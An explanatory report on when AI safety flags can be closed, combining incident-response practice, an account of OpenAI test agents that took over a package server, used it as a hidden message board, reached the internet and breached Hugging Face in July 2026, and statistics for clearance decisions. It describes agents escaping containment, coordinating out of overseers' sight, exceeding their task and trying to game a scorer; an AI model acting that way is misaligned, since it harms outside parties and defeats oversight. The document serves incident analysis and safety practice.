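# Closing and Downgrading AI Safety Flags: Premature Clearance, Verification and Sign-off

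## What a safety flag is and what it means to close one

A safety flag is a recorded warning that an AI system has caused or could cause harm. Monitoring software may raise one when an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own) opens a file it has no reason to open. A tester may raise one when a new model turns out to be good at breaking into computers. Engineers, customers and outside researchers raise them too. Most flags are eventually closed, which means someone ends active work on them after deciding that the alarm was false, that the company can accept the problem, or that a fix is in place. Premature closure means closing a flag, lowering its severity or letting a release go ahead despite it before the evidence supports doing so.

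Developers have to close flags because monitors produce more warnings than any staff could pursue, and a company that never closed one would soon be unable to tell which warnings still needed attention. But a closed flag looks much the same in the register whether it was closed for good reasons or bad ones.

### Incidents and hazards

The standard vocabulary comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm of one of four kinds:

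- (a) injury or damage to people's health;
- (b) disruption of the running of critical infrastructure;
- (c) violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that safeguard basic rights, workers' rights and intellectual property;
- (d) damage to property, to communities or to the natural environment.

The definition of an AI hazard is almost the same as that of an AI incident, except that the event has not caused harm but "could plausibly lead to" an incident. Perset and Aranda count near misses as hazards. They also define serious versions of both terms, for deaths and harms of similar weight, and point out that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. This is a reason to be careful about closing minor flags one at a time.

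Other writers define incidents more broadly. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents, and they found no consensus definition as of July 2025. In cybersecurity, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) treats a violation of security policy as an incident whether or not it causes damage. Suppose an agent breaks out of its test environment and an engineer stops it before it damages anything. Perset and Aranda would call this a hazard, while Wei and Heim would call it an incident. A company whose rules require urgent action only for incidents would have to act urgently under the second definition but not the first. For safety work, it makes sense to follow the cybersecurity approach and call it an incident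 when an AI system has caused harm or broken a safety boundary. A hazard is then a condition or capability that could plausibly lead to an incident but has not yet done so.

The OECD also runs a public monitor that gathers such events from the news. One entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face*, covers the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, by models that OpenAI was testing. The entry's severity label is "AI incident", on the grounds that the attack compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure, which falls under harm (b), and that the harm actually occurred. The entry also lists economic or property harm and reputational harm, with business as the affected party.

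Perset and Aranda place financial harm, and reputational harm to organisations, under (d), so the entry's harm types fall under a different category from its stated reason. Whether a site for sharing models is critical infrastructure is also debatable. The label applies either way, since any one of the four harms is enough.

A language model wrote both the summary and the reason, as the entry discloses. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models first classify each news event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated, and then classify the individual articles about it. If two articles out of three are classified as "hazard", the event's label changes to match. The monitor adds articles to an event for up to four days, and the OECD does not independently verify their content. The label is therefore an initial classification of the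 event based on early press coverage, not a finding on whether the problem persists. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) also offers no specific guidance on preventive or corrective action after an event.

### Where flags come from

Many flags come from automated monitoring, software that reads logs or an agent's actions and raises an alert when something looks wrong. NIST advises organisations to filter monitoring output to an amount people can read, and to tune their monitors until false positives (alerts with nothing behind them) and false negatives (real events without an alert) reach "acceptable levels". These alerts usually include a good record of what happened but little information about what it meant.

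Capability tests, in which a developer gives a model tasks to learn what it can do, produce a different kind of flag. For example, OpenAI uses ExploitGym to measure whether a model can find and exploit security holes, and runs it without some of the safeguards in its public products so that the score reflects the model's full ability. A worrying score points to a hazard, but nothing has gone wrong yet, so the argument is over whether the test measured the right thing.

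People inside and outside the company also raise flags. NIST wants every organisation to have a way for third parties to report possible incidents, and wants those reports "taken seriously". Wei and Heim found that some AI developers have no channel through which users or the public can report harm, and that existing forms do not always record what the harm was. They compare AI with pesticides, where farm workers, doctors and poison control centres each have part of the information. An outside reporter may have seen the effect first-hand but have no access to the logs that would explain it.

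The remaining source is events in deployed products, some of which several governments now require developers to report. Wei and Heim cite a case in which an AI system accidentally deleted all of a company's code. The harm in such a case is clear, so the dispute is about whether the model, the software around it, or the person who gave it the instructions caused it.

### The life of a flag

Suppose a developer uses a coding agent on its own software. A monitor raises a flag because the agent has opened a file of passwords that its task did not require.

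An analyst takes the flag in the morning and triages it. NIST describes triage as a preliminary review to verify that an incident has occurred and then estimate its severity and urgency. She confirms that the log entry is genuine and rates the flag "high". It goes ahead of older flags with lower ratings, in line with NIST's advice that organisations with limited resources should not handle incidents in order of arrival.

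The analyst then investigates what happened, why, and how far it extends. NIST counts determining the extent among the hardest parts of the job and recommends looking for signs of the incident on other possible targets as well as the known one. A team that skips this search, or does it superficially, may underestimate the incident and let it continue unnoticed elsewhere. So the analyst checks the agent's other runs and finds eleven more in which it opened password files, each time after getting stuck on its task.

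Meanwhile a colleague has changed the passwords and blocked access to the folder. This is containment, which stops the immediate harm or blocks the route the harm took. NIST suggests deciding in advance how long such a measure should last, whether hours for an emergency workaround, two weeks for a temporary one, or permanently. But the agent still looks for passwords whenever it gets stuck, and it could search other folders.

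Remediation addresses the cause. The developer retrains the agent to ask for help when it is stuck and moves all working passwords out of its reach. The equivalent step in ordinary cybersecurity, which NIST calls eradication, can mean deleting malware or disabling a stolen account, and an engineer can show exactly what was deleted or disabled. A trained habit is not a file that can be deleted, so the evidence that it is gone has to come from the agent's behaviour.

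That makes verification the most important stage. The analyst gives the retrained agent tasks it is sure to get stuck on, and plants dummy passwords in places the old block did not cover. NIST recommends verifying a repair before a system goes back into use and monitoring the system afterwards. It also recommends using criteria to declare that recovery is over, and writing a report on the incident and the response. If nobody wrote down the criteria beforehand, teams tend to close the flag when they run out of time. The analyst closes the flag once the criteria are met. Three weeks later, the monitor detects the agent copying an access token from another program, and she reopens the flag.

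Real flags don't always go through every stage in order. Teams often have to contain a problem before anyone understands its cause, and a false alarm goes straight from triage to closing. NIST also acknowledges that a more thorough investigation may conflict with a quick return to normal operations, a tension that no procedure removes.

### Four grounds for closing

A flag can be closed because it was false, someone accepted the risk, the cause was fixed, or the matter is out of scope. Evidence for one of these reasons may be worthless for another.

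To close the password flag as false, the analyst needs a verified explanation for what the monitor recorded. Perhaps an engineer was working under the agent's account that night, which she can confirm or rule out from the login records. An unchecked innocent explanation is not enough, because one nearly always exists. NIST tells organisations to consider known false positives when they decide whether to declare an incident, but resemblance to earlier false alarms only makes a false alarm more likely and does not establish one. A flag can also be correct when no damage followed, as it would be if the agent opened the file but never used the passwords.

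A developer who accepts the risk concedes that the flag is true. The decision requires an honest estimate of the risk, which Perset and Aranda treat as a function of both the probability of an event and the severity of its consequences. In their example, the risk of an explosion at a chemical plant is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. An acceptance therefore applies only to a particular setting. The developer could reasonably tolerate a password-hunting agent on an isolated machine that holds only dummy passwords, but moving the same agent onto customers' computers changes the risk, and the old acceptance no longer applies. The record should state who accepted the risk, for what setting, and which changes would reopen the question.

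A claim that the cause is fixed requires a known cause, a change that acts on it, and a test that failed before the change and passes after it. A test the agent would always have passed cannot show that anything improved. The test should also cover routes other than the one the agent first took. The usual mistake is to close the flag on evidence of containment, such as new passwords, a blocked folder, and a week without alerts from the monitor. There would also be no alerts if the agent were unrepaired and had found a route the monitor does not cover.

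Ruling a flag out of scope is a decision about who is responsible for the problem, and it does not reduce the danger. Wei and Heim distinguish AI safety, which protects outsiders from the system, from AI security, which protects the system from outsiders. An agent that takes its own company's passwords doesn't fit neatly into either category. The security team can treat this as a model behaviour problem while the safety team treats it as an access control problem, and each can close the flag in good faith. Closing a flag as out of scope therefore requires a written rule that assigns the problem to another team, and confirmation that the other team has taken it on.

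Closing notes can blur all this. "Low risk, mitigated, could not reproduce" borrows from three of the grounds and may satisfy none of them.

### Closing, downgrading and clearance

The same invented flag illustrates three decisions that people easily confuse. Suppose the developer's rules halt the agent while a "high" flag is open. On Tuesday the analyst learns that the passwords in the file had expired, so she lowers the flag to "medium", which requires a repair within thirty days. She has downgraded the flag, but it is still open and work on it continues with less urgency.

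On Thursday a release manager decides that the next version of the agent can go to customers. This decision is a clearance, which applies only to the release, so the flag stays open. A month later the retrained agent passes its tests, the analyst marks the flag closed, and active work on it ends.

Each of these decisions can be wrong while the other two are right. The expired passwords reduced the damage the agent could have done that night, but they had no bearing on its habit of looking for passwords, which the release manager needed to know about. When the analyst lowered the rating on Tuesday, this also restarted the agent, because only a "high" flag halts it. Where the required response depends on the rating, a downgrade can have the same effect as a clearance but may get less scrutiny.

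### False clearance and needless hold

A decision to clear or hold can go wrong in two ways. In a false clearance, the run or release goes ahead while the hazard is still present. In a needless hold, the developer keeps work stopped over a hazard that never existed or no longer exists.

A false clearance leaves in place a hazard that may go on to cause harm. Less obviously, it also leads people to stop paying attention to that hazard. Engineers lift the containment, the analyst moves to other work, and the next alert of the same kind looks like a problem that somebody has already solved.

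A needless hold leaves computers idle, delays products and keeps users waiting for something useful. It also reduces safety, because responders spend time on a false alarm that they could have spent on a real problem, and staff who have sat through several pointless stoppages may become slower to raise the next flag.

Holds and false clearances affect different people at different times. The team that stops work feels a hold at once and can measure what it loses. A false clearance may do no harm for months, and then it may harm strangers. When a justified hold works, no harm occurs, so from outside it is hard to tell from a needless one. This doesn't prove that developers clear flags too readily, but it is a reason to expect pressure in that direction.

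False clearance depends on the facts about the hazard and premature closure on whether the decision was justified, so either can happen without the other. If the analyst had closed the password flag without looking at any other run, the closure would have been premature even if the agent had never touched a password again. If she had tested for weeks, found nothing and closed the flag, and the agent had then failed in a way that no test known at the time could have revealed, she would have given a false clearance without closing the flag prematurely.

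The decision to close a flag should be judged by the available evidence because outcomes depend on luck as well as skill. If one flag in fifty is real, an analyst who closes all fifty unread will be right forty-nine times, and her record will look excellent until she reaches the real one. Outcomes are still useful feedback, and a run of false clearances is good evidence that the standard was too low, but outcomes cannot settle whether a particular decision was sound. The available evidence must also include whatever a routine check would have found. Otherwise, analysts could defend a bad closure by saying they hadn't looked.

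In its report on the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have led to a faster response. Whether its staff closed those signals prematurely depends on what they knew at the time and what they could have learned by looking further.

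## The warnings OpenAI closed before its agents breached Hugging Face

OpenAI staff came across the behaviour behind the Hugging Face breach three times in the seven weeks before it happened. In late May 2026, a team saw an agent breaking the rules on communication and internet access. On June 27 and July 5, security staff responded to alerts about agents in a hacking test. Each time, the agents kept working or soon resumed, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face.

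Almost everything the public knows about these decisions comes from OpenAI's technical report and its blog post *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, both published on August 26, 2026. OpenAI has not published the alerts or the responders' notes, so readers must partly infer the reasons for each decision.

### The package server

The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that are supposed to keep a model's actions from affecting anything outside. Some tasks needed extra software, so OpenAI let agents download it from an internal copy of Artifactory, JFrog's program for storing and fetching software packages. Many of the agents had no internet access of their own, but the package server did because it had to fetch the packages. The agents shared a login for that server.

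This left two gaps. An agent could save a file on the server where other agents would find it, and it could reach the internet by tricking the server into fetching a web page.

### Late May: a team sees the message board

On May 12 an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed, so it saved a note on the server asking other agents to upload the file. The next day other agents began finding such notes, and over time they turned the server into a message board. By May 26 agents had also used the server to reach the internet.

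Around then, an internal team saw instances of forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, but training continued while both gaps remained open. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom it told or whether it opened a flag.

This was probably the easiest time to act, because the model that later drove most of the attack was still in training. OpenAI was using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing a task and makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply during one of the training runs that contributed to this model.

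The team had seen one agent on the board. If it had asked who else was reading and writing the notes, it would probably have found that many agents were, and that OpenAI might be training them to do it more. That would have been a reason to pause the training run, which is a bigger decision than telling someone about an agent that misbehaved.

### June 27: on-call staff let the run continue

On the evening of June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run used a flaw in the package server to make themselves administrators. Within half an hour they had created two administrator accounts.

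The next day a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced the sweep to the ExploitGym run and, according to the technical report, linked it to agents using the package server as an improvised message board and as a way into the network. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the run.

OpenAI has not said why the warnings were closed, but a plausible reason is that in a test of hacking ability, signs of hacking look like the test working as intended. Models had also cheated on ExploitGym before, but had stayed within the sandbox and the material provided, according to Jingxuan He, one of the researchers behind the benchmark, whom Doan and Anderson interviewed in *Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*.

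Tracing an alert to a test shows only where the activity came from. The agents' task was to attack particular pieces of software, which did not permit them to scan OpenAI's research network or coordinate with one another. If the responders knew what the technical report implies they knew, their decision was premature on the evidence they already had. They had confirmed that the alert was genuine and that the agents had crossed a boundary, but accepted the risk without finding out how large it was.

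The report may describe the June activity using knowledge gained in August, in which case the responders understood less at the time. Even so, a routine check of the server's user list could have changed the decision. The agents had become administrators before the alert, so the list should have shown the new accounts. Responders did find an unauthorised user there eight days later.

Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a related criticism by Daniel Alabi, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, that OpenAI relied on an assessment made at the start of the test, although a long-running agent can acquire new abilities. Alabi argues that each such change should prompt a new decision about whether the task continues. The agents gained a new ability when they took control of the package server, but nobody reassessed the run in response. From June 29 they were also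 running their own commands on the server.

### July 5: OpenAI repairs the server and restarts the tests

The agents used the server so heavily that it crashed late on July 4. The alert that followed on July 5 led to a much more thorough response. Responders found the unauthorised user, altered settings, and add-ons that let agents run commands, which together meant that agents had taken control of the server. The responders took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials.

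According to OpenAI's timeline, a rebuilt server was online less than five and a half hours after responders opened a security incident. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work, blocked the path that had let agents become administrators, and restricted the requests agents could make. On July 6 it reported the flaw to JFrog. Three attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt server failed that day, though OpenAI has not said who made them. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.

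This was a competent response to a hacked server. The responders found out how agents had gained control and closed that route, but they do not seem to have determined what the agents had been using the server for.

OpenAI writes that the message board's existence, and the significance of the agents' communication, "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents at the time. Yet one team had seen activity on the board in late May, and by OpenAI's account the June responders had connected the port sweep to the board. The messages were probably also in the storage that responders had just preserved. OpenAI has since conceded that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit traditional categories of safety or security incident, which may partly explain why the information never reached the people who needed it.

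Rebuilding the server wiped the message board, but only as a side effect. For a short time, the problem would have looked solved even to someone who knew about the board.

The repair also left the model unchanged. OpenAI had trained it during the weeks when agents had the message board and internet access, and a new server could not remove whatever it had learned then, so the model still had it when it returned on July 7. Staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), several researchers told the investigators that the models involved had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May.

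Before restarting, OpenAI needed to know whether agents on the new server could still leave each other messages or reach the internet by any route. It could have tested this by giving a small group of agents impossible tasks and watching what they did. The three failed attempts on July 6 were much weaker evidence, since they showed only that those particular requests didn't work.

Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server just after midnight on July 8 (all times are UTC), within about a day of the restart. That afternoon they had a message board again, this time writing their messages as folder names.

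A short test might have missed the flaws that let the agents out, since nobody knew about them. But a test aimed at communication would have had a good chance of revealing that agents could post to the message board, because METR found that they could do so with the minimal permissions they needed to install packages. OpenAI has not said who approved the restart or whether anyone proposed such a test.

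### July 8 to 20: the attack and the late alert

About 1,200 agents used the main new message board between July 8 and July 13, and METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

The test encouraged cheating. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours, agents worked out how to generate the codes that count as correct answers. But they expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained a code, so they kept looking for a way to fool it.

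METR's investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face more to find out how the scoring worked than to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't include the check the agents were worried about, so they could have submitted the codes they already had.

Agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but over 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the board while it was under way quickly joined in. At least in July, their reasoning contained clear evidence of a problem for anyone who read it, which matters for judging the earlier decisions.

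For METR's investigation, three people had about 1,300 very long transcripts to review, and they relied heavily on AI agents that made mistakes and sometimes described the behaviour too charitably. OpenAI set the review period at June 26 to July 13, and virtually all the transcripts date from July 7 or later. The investigation is good evidence of what the agents did in July, but it did not cover OpenAI's response process or examine whether staff had been right to let the work continue.

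On July 10, the agents found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in public data. Early the next morning, they got the company's servers to reveal secrets, and by July 12 they had administrator-level access to several of its computing clusters. Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on July 16, when OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible.

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. It could also have asked whether its own agents might be the attackers, and someone who knew about the message board and the internet access would have had reason to. Agents in an unrelated run had used exposed Hugging Face credentials in May, although OpenAI has not said whether anyone noticed at the time.

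OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual account activity linked to the package server at 12:03 on July 19. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud storage for passwords and keys, took over the machine that the package server ran on, and created another administrator account. Responders were right to stop the runs, but the agents were working faster than the people investigating them.

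On July 20, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym completely. Responders also disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages, this time shutting down the message board deliberately.

The alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends. OpenAI has not cited this as a factor, but on-call staff are likely to have fewer colleagues around then who might recognise a strange alert.

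### Would OpenAI's current monitors have helped?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged security staff "more than a day" before the agents breached Hugging Face. The system uses AI to read an agent's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought, along with its actions. OpenAI had monitors of this type before the incident, but they did not run on these tests.

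The timing is plausible, since a monitor would have had plenty of activity to detect before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. By then, the agents had been able to access the internet for more than three days, and the new message board had been in use for two and a half days.

The claim is still an estimate that OpenAI made afterwards about its own product. When its researchers reviewed old runs, they used what they had learned from this incident to improve their monitor's recall, the share of bad behaviour it catches. OpenAI has not said how much of that improvement is in the deployed system. If much of it is, the result makes the system look better than it is, since a monitor tuned on an incident ought to detect that incident. OpenAI also has not published how many false alarms the system would have raised over the same days. METR and Redwood did not check the claim,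 because the effectiveness of safeguards was outside their scope.

A larger problem is that OpenAI's staff had already received alerts on June 27, two weeks before the breach, and on July 5, nearly six days before it. Paging someone a day ahead would have helped only if that person had then stopped the run.

OpenAI could reasonably reply that a port sweep is ambiguous, whereas one agent involved in the attack wrote "This is arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning. A responder who had read that would have found it harder to dismiss the activity as part of the test. OpenAI also now expects staff to pause the activity behind the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If responders had followed such a rule on June 27, the run would probably have stopped, even without the new monitors.

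### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI's two accounts differ on how much blame its staff should bear. In the technical report, the company writes that some early signals "could have triggered" an earlier response, and in the blog post that they "should have triggered" one. Only the second wording admits a mistake. In the blog post, OpenAI also lists among the contributing factors weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warnings. The sequence of decisions supports "should", at least for June 27 and for the restart on July 7.

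According to a summary by Townhall (2026), a conservative opinion site, a September article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* argued that the incident was chiefly a human failure, in which people had disabled safeguards for the test and let it continue. Townhall adds that engineers recognised that the model was exploiting a weakness and "chose not to intervene". That goes further than OpenAI's account. OpenAI says that on-call staff let a run continue in June, but that the company learned of the July attack on Hugging Face only after it was over. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone watched the attack and allowed it.

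Other critics also hold OpenAI responsible. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, calls the story of machines going rogue a distraction from the real problem. The security company Bitdefender similarly argues on its blog that OpenAI is accountable for failing to isolate its test system.

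Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this and that the best scientists still don't know how to prevent one. If she is right, better decisions in June and July might have stopped this attack without solving the underlying problem. Her point also makes the June decision harder to excuse, because staff had reason to think such an attack was possible. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, similarly argues that expert assessments and test results had already suggested that leading models could carry out such an attack.

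The critics are right that people made the decisions that let the tests go on, and that OpenAI is responsible for those decisions. But the models' behaviour also mattered. Nobody told the agents to rebuild their message board on July 8, and they did so within about a day of getting the chance. If the agents are treated as ordinary software that ran into a faulty server, the natural response is to repair the server and restart the tests, as OpenAI did on July 7.

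## How much evidence a closing decision needs

OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on July 7, the day after three attempts to reach outside sites through the rebuilt server failed. Three attempts seems like too few. To say how many would have been enough, OpenAI needed to estimate how likely the problem was to persist and judge how much worse restarting too early would be than waiting.

### The closing threshold

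Call p the probability that the hazard behind a flag is real. L is the loss from a false clearance, and C is the cost of holding a false alarm open. Closing does damage only if the hazard is real, so on average it costs p × L. Holding wastes effort only if the alarm is false, so on average it costs (1 − p) × C. Closing is the better choice when

p × L < (1 − p) × C

which rearranges to

p < C / (C + L).

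If clearing a real problem and keeping a false alarm open are equally bad, an analyst should close any flag that is less than 50 percent likely to be real. If clearing a real problem is 100 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1/101, so the analyst should close a flag only when the chance that it is real is below about 1 percent.

Medicine has had the same rule since the 1970s, as a model of when doctors should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, although few doctors use it. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who doesn't. Holding a flag open corresponds to treating, so replacing B with L and H with C gives the same formula.

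Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn that the formula assumes the probability and the stakes are independent. If they aren't, the same fact can be counted twice. In the earlier example, the expired passwords reduced L but not p. If the analyst had lowered both, she would have counted the expiry twice.

### Three clean checks

Suppose one flag in ten is real, and the analyst's check misses 30 percent of real hazards and correctly passes 90 percent of harmless cases. Out of 1,000 flags, 100 are real and 900 are false. The check comes back clean for 30 of the real flags and 810 of the false ones, so a flag with one clean check still has a 30 in 840 chance of being real, or 3.6 percent. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a probability given new evidence.

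The table shows the results of further checks on the same 1,000 flags, counting only those that have passed every check so far. The last two columns give the total loss from closing or holding all of these remaining flags when L is 100 times C.

| Clean checks | Real flags left | False flags left | Chance a flag is real | Cost of closing all | Cost of holding all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 900 | 10% | 10,000 C | 900 C |
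| 1 | 30 | 810 | 3.6% | 3,000 C | 810 C |
| 2 | 9 | 729 | 1.2% | 900 C | 729 C |
| 3 | 2.7 | 656 | 0.4% | 270 C | 656 C |

Two clean checks are not enough, though only just. After the third, closing is clearly cheaper.

The arithmetic is easier in odds. The flag starts at odds of 1 to 9, and each clean check divides the odds by three, giving 1 to 27, then 1 to 81, then 1 to 243. The analyst can close the flag once the odds are below 1 to 100, which takes three clean checks. A check that raises an alarm multiplies the odds by seven, which nearly cancels two clean ones.

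All this assumes that the checks are independent, so a hazard the first check missed is no harder than any other for the second to catch. If later checks only repeat the first one's mistakes, the probability stays at 3.6 percent. In *Sensitivity of RT-PCR testing of upper respiratory tract samples for SARS-CoV-2*, two swabs detected 90.6 percent of cases among hospital patients with COVID-19, and a third added only 2.2 percentage points, although some patients never had a third.

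The threshold compares closing with holding, but the analyst can usually run another check instead. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* describes how medicine allows for this with two thresholds. Doctors rule the disease out below the lower one, treat above the upper one, and investigate further in between. In the example, a third check is worth running if the effort it takes is less than about half of C. Even after three clean checks, a fourth would be worth running if the effort were less than about a fifth of C. So a flag that has fallen below the threshold may still deserve another check if that check takes little effort.

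### What clean trials rule out

The 30 percent miss rate depends on how often the hazard occurs. The first trial will reveal a hazard that occurs on every run, but almost any test will miss one that occurs once in a million runs.

After n independent trials without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This rule of three comes from setting the chance of n clean trials, which is (1 − r)^n for a failure rate of r, to 5 percent and solving for r. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for samples of more than 30 to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. For three trials, the exact bound is 63 percent. Even if OpenAI's three failed attempts had been a random sample of what its agents might try, they would have been compatible with most attempts succeeding.

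Three hundred clean trials bring the upper bound on the failure rate down to 1 percent. For a system that people use a million times a day, that still allows 10,000 failures a day. A system that fails once in 10,000 uses would pass all 300 trials 97 percent of the time and then fail about 100 times a day. A developer would need three million clean trials to bring the bound down to one failure a day.

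*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies failure rate by volume, and describes this as a first approximation that ignores correlated failures and deliberate attacks. The result also depends on what the tester counts as a failure. The paper's strictest definition covers only harmful answers, while its broadest adds gibberish and failures to refuse.

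In the worked example, a check of 300 trials misses 30 percent of real hazards only if those hazards appear about once in every 250 trials. If they are rarer, the check misses more of them, and three clean checks are less reassuring than the table suggests.

But the upper bound is not a best guess. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, discuss a new contrast agent for X-rays that 167 patients had received without a serious reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. Winkler et al. instead assumed that the new agent was probably about as risky as the old one, and got an average estimate of 0.022 percent and an upper bound of 0.11 percent. Relevant experience can therefore replace some extra trials, if the new case really resembles the old ones.

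Another way to run fewer trials is to get more information from each. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured how likely a model was to give a harmful answer to each test question, not just whether it did so once. A question that the model nearly always refuses can still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. They fitted a line through the ten riskiest questions and extended it to predict the risk across much larger numbers of questions. Forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of the misuse cases. But when they forecast the risk of the single riskiest question, their method underestimated it about a third of the time, which is the kind of error that leads to a false clearance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a way of scoring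 such forecasts that can penalise underestimates more heavily, which makes sense whenever L is larger than C.

### Trials from the wrong distribution

The rule of three holds only for trials that resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 both failed 0.0 percent of the extremist-content prompts in one of OpenAI's standard tests, which uses difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. In real conversations, however, the rate of extremist content rose from 0.8 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.2 to 4.6 with GPT-5.4. More trials with the same prompts might never have revealed the increase.

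OpenAI's researchers tried to fix this by taking real ChatGPT conversations, removing identifying details, and having the new model write the next reply. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the difficult prompts on the same categories. The method also avoids much of the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test.

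A simulation with realistic conversations still underestimated how often GPT-5.4 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

The sample size also limited what the researchers could detect. With about 700,000 sampled conversations, they could claim to detect new kinds of misbehaviour only above a rate of 0.00286 percent, or about 29 cases a day in a product with a million daily conversations. That is nearly seven times the rule-of-three figure, because they required at least ten sightings of each kind and allowed for up to ten kinds. The claim also assumed that their audit would recognise any behaviour that appeared ten times. A failure that occurs once in ten million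 conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million, but would occur about every ten days in the same product.

Unrepresentative trials can still be useful if the tester knows how they differ from real use. For example, a tester who runs risky tasks ten times as often as customers request them can give each of those results a tenth of the weight. This correction isn't possible when no one knows how the test prompts relate to real use.

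### Fixing the stopping point in advance

If the analyst reruns a failed check until it passes, with up to three tries in total, and then closes the flag, she would close 66 percent of real hazards. If she required three clean checks in a row, she would close 2.7 percent. A flag that has failed two checks and then passed one has about a 64 percent chance of being real, but the closing note may mention only the pass.

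The same mistake can happen with long runs of trials. Suppose a team responds to each failure with a fix that does nothing, then restarts its count of clean trials. If the system fails in 1% of trials, it will still eventually produce 300 clean trials in a row, after about 1,900 trials on average. Holmes and Walker (2026) note in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference* that classical tests assume a sample size chosen beforehand, so looking at the data along the way invalidates their error guarantees.

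The statistician Abraham Wald worked out a solution in the 1940s. In his *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, which *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) cites, the tester can look after every result but must set the stopping limits before the first one. She keeps a running ratio of how well two rival explanations account for all the results so far, and stops when it crosses either limit. For the example flag, the analyst could decide in advance to close it if the odds of a real hazard fall below 1 to 100 and to treat it as real if they rise above 9 to 1. Three clean checks in a row would close the flag, and three alarms in a row would confirm it. If the results are mixed, she keeps checking until the odds cross a limit, counting every alarm so far.

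*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies a modern version of this idea to releases. The developer chooses a tolerance and a confidence level, then tests until it can conclude, at that confidence level, that the chance of a new kind of failure in the next session is below the tolerance. The method works like a series of bets. In a simplified version with a tolerance of 10 percent, a gambler starts with $1. Each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.55. If new kinds of failure occur in 10 percent of sessions, the game is fair, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in twenty. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the true rate is below 10 percent, however often the developer checks the balance.

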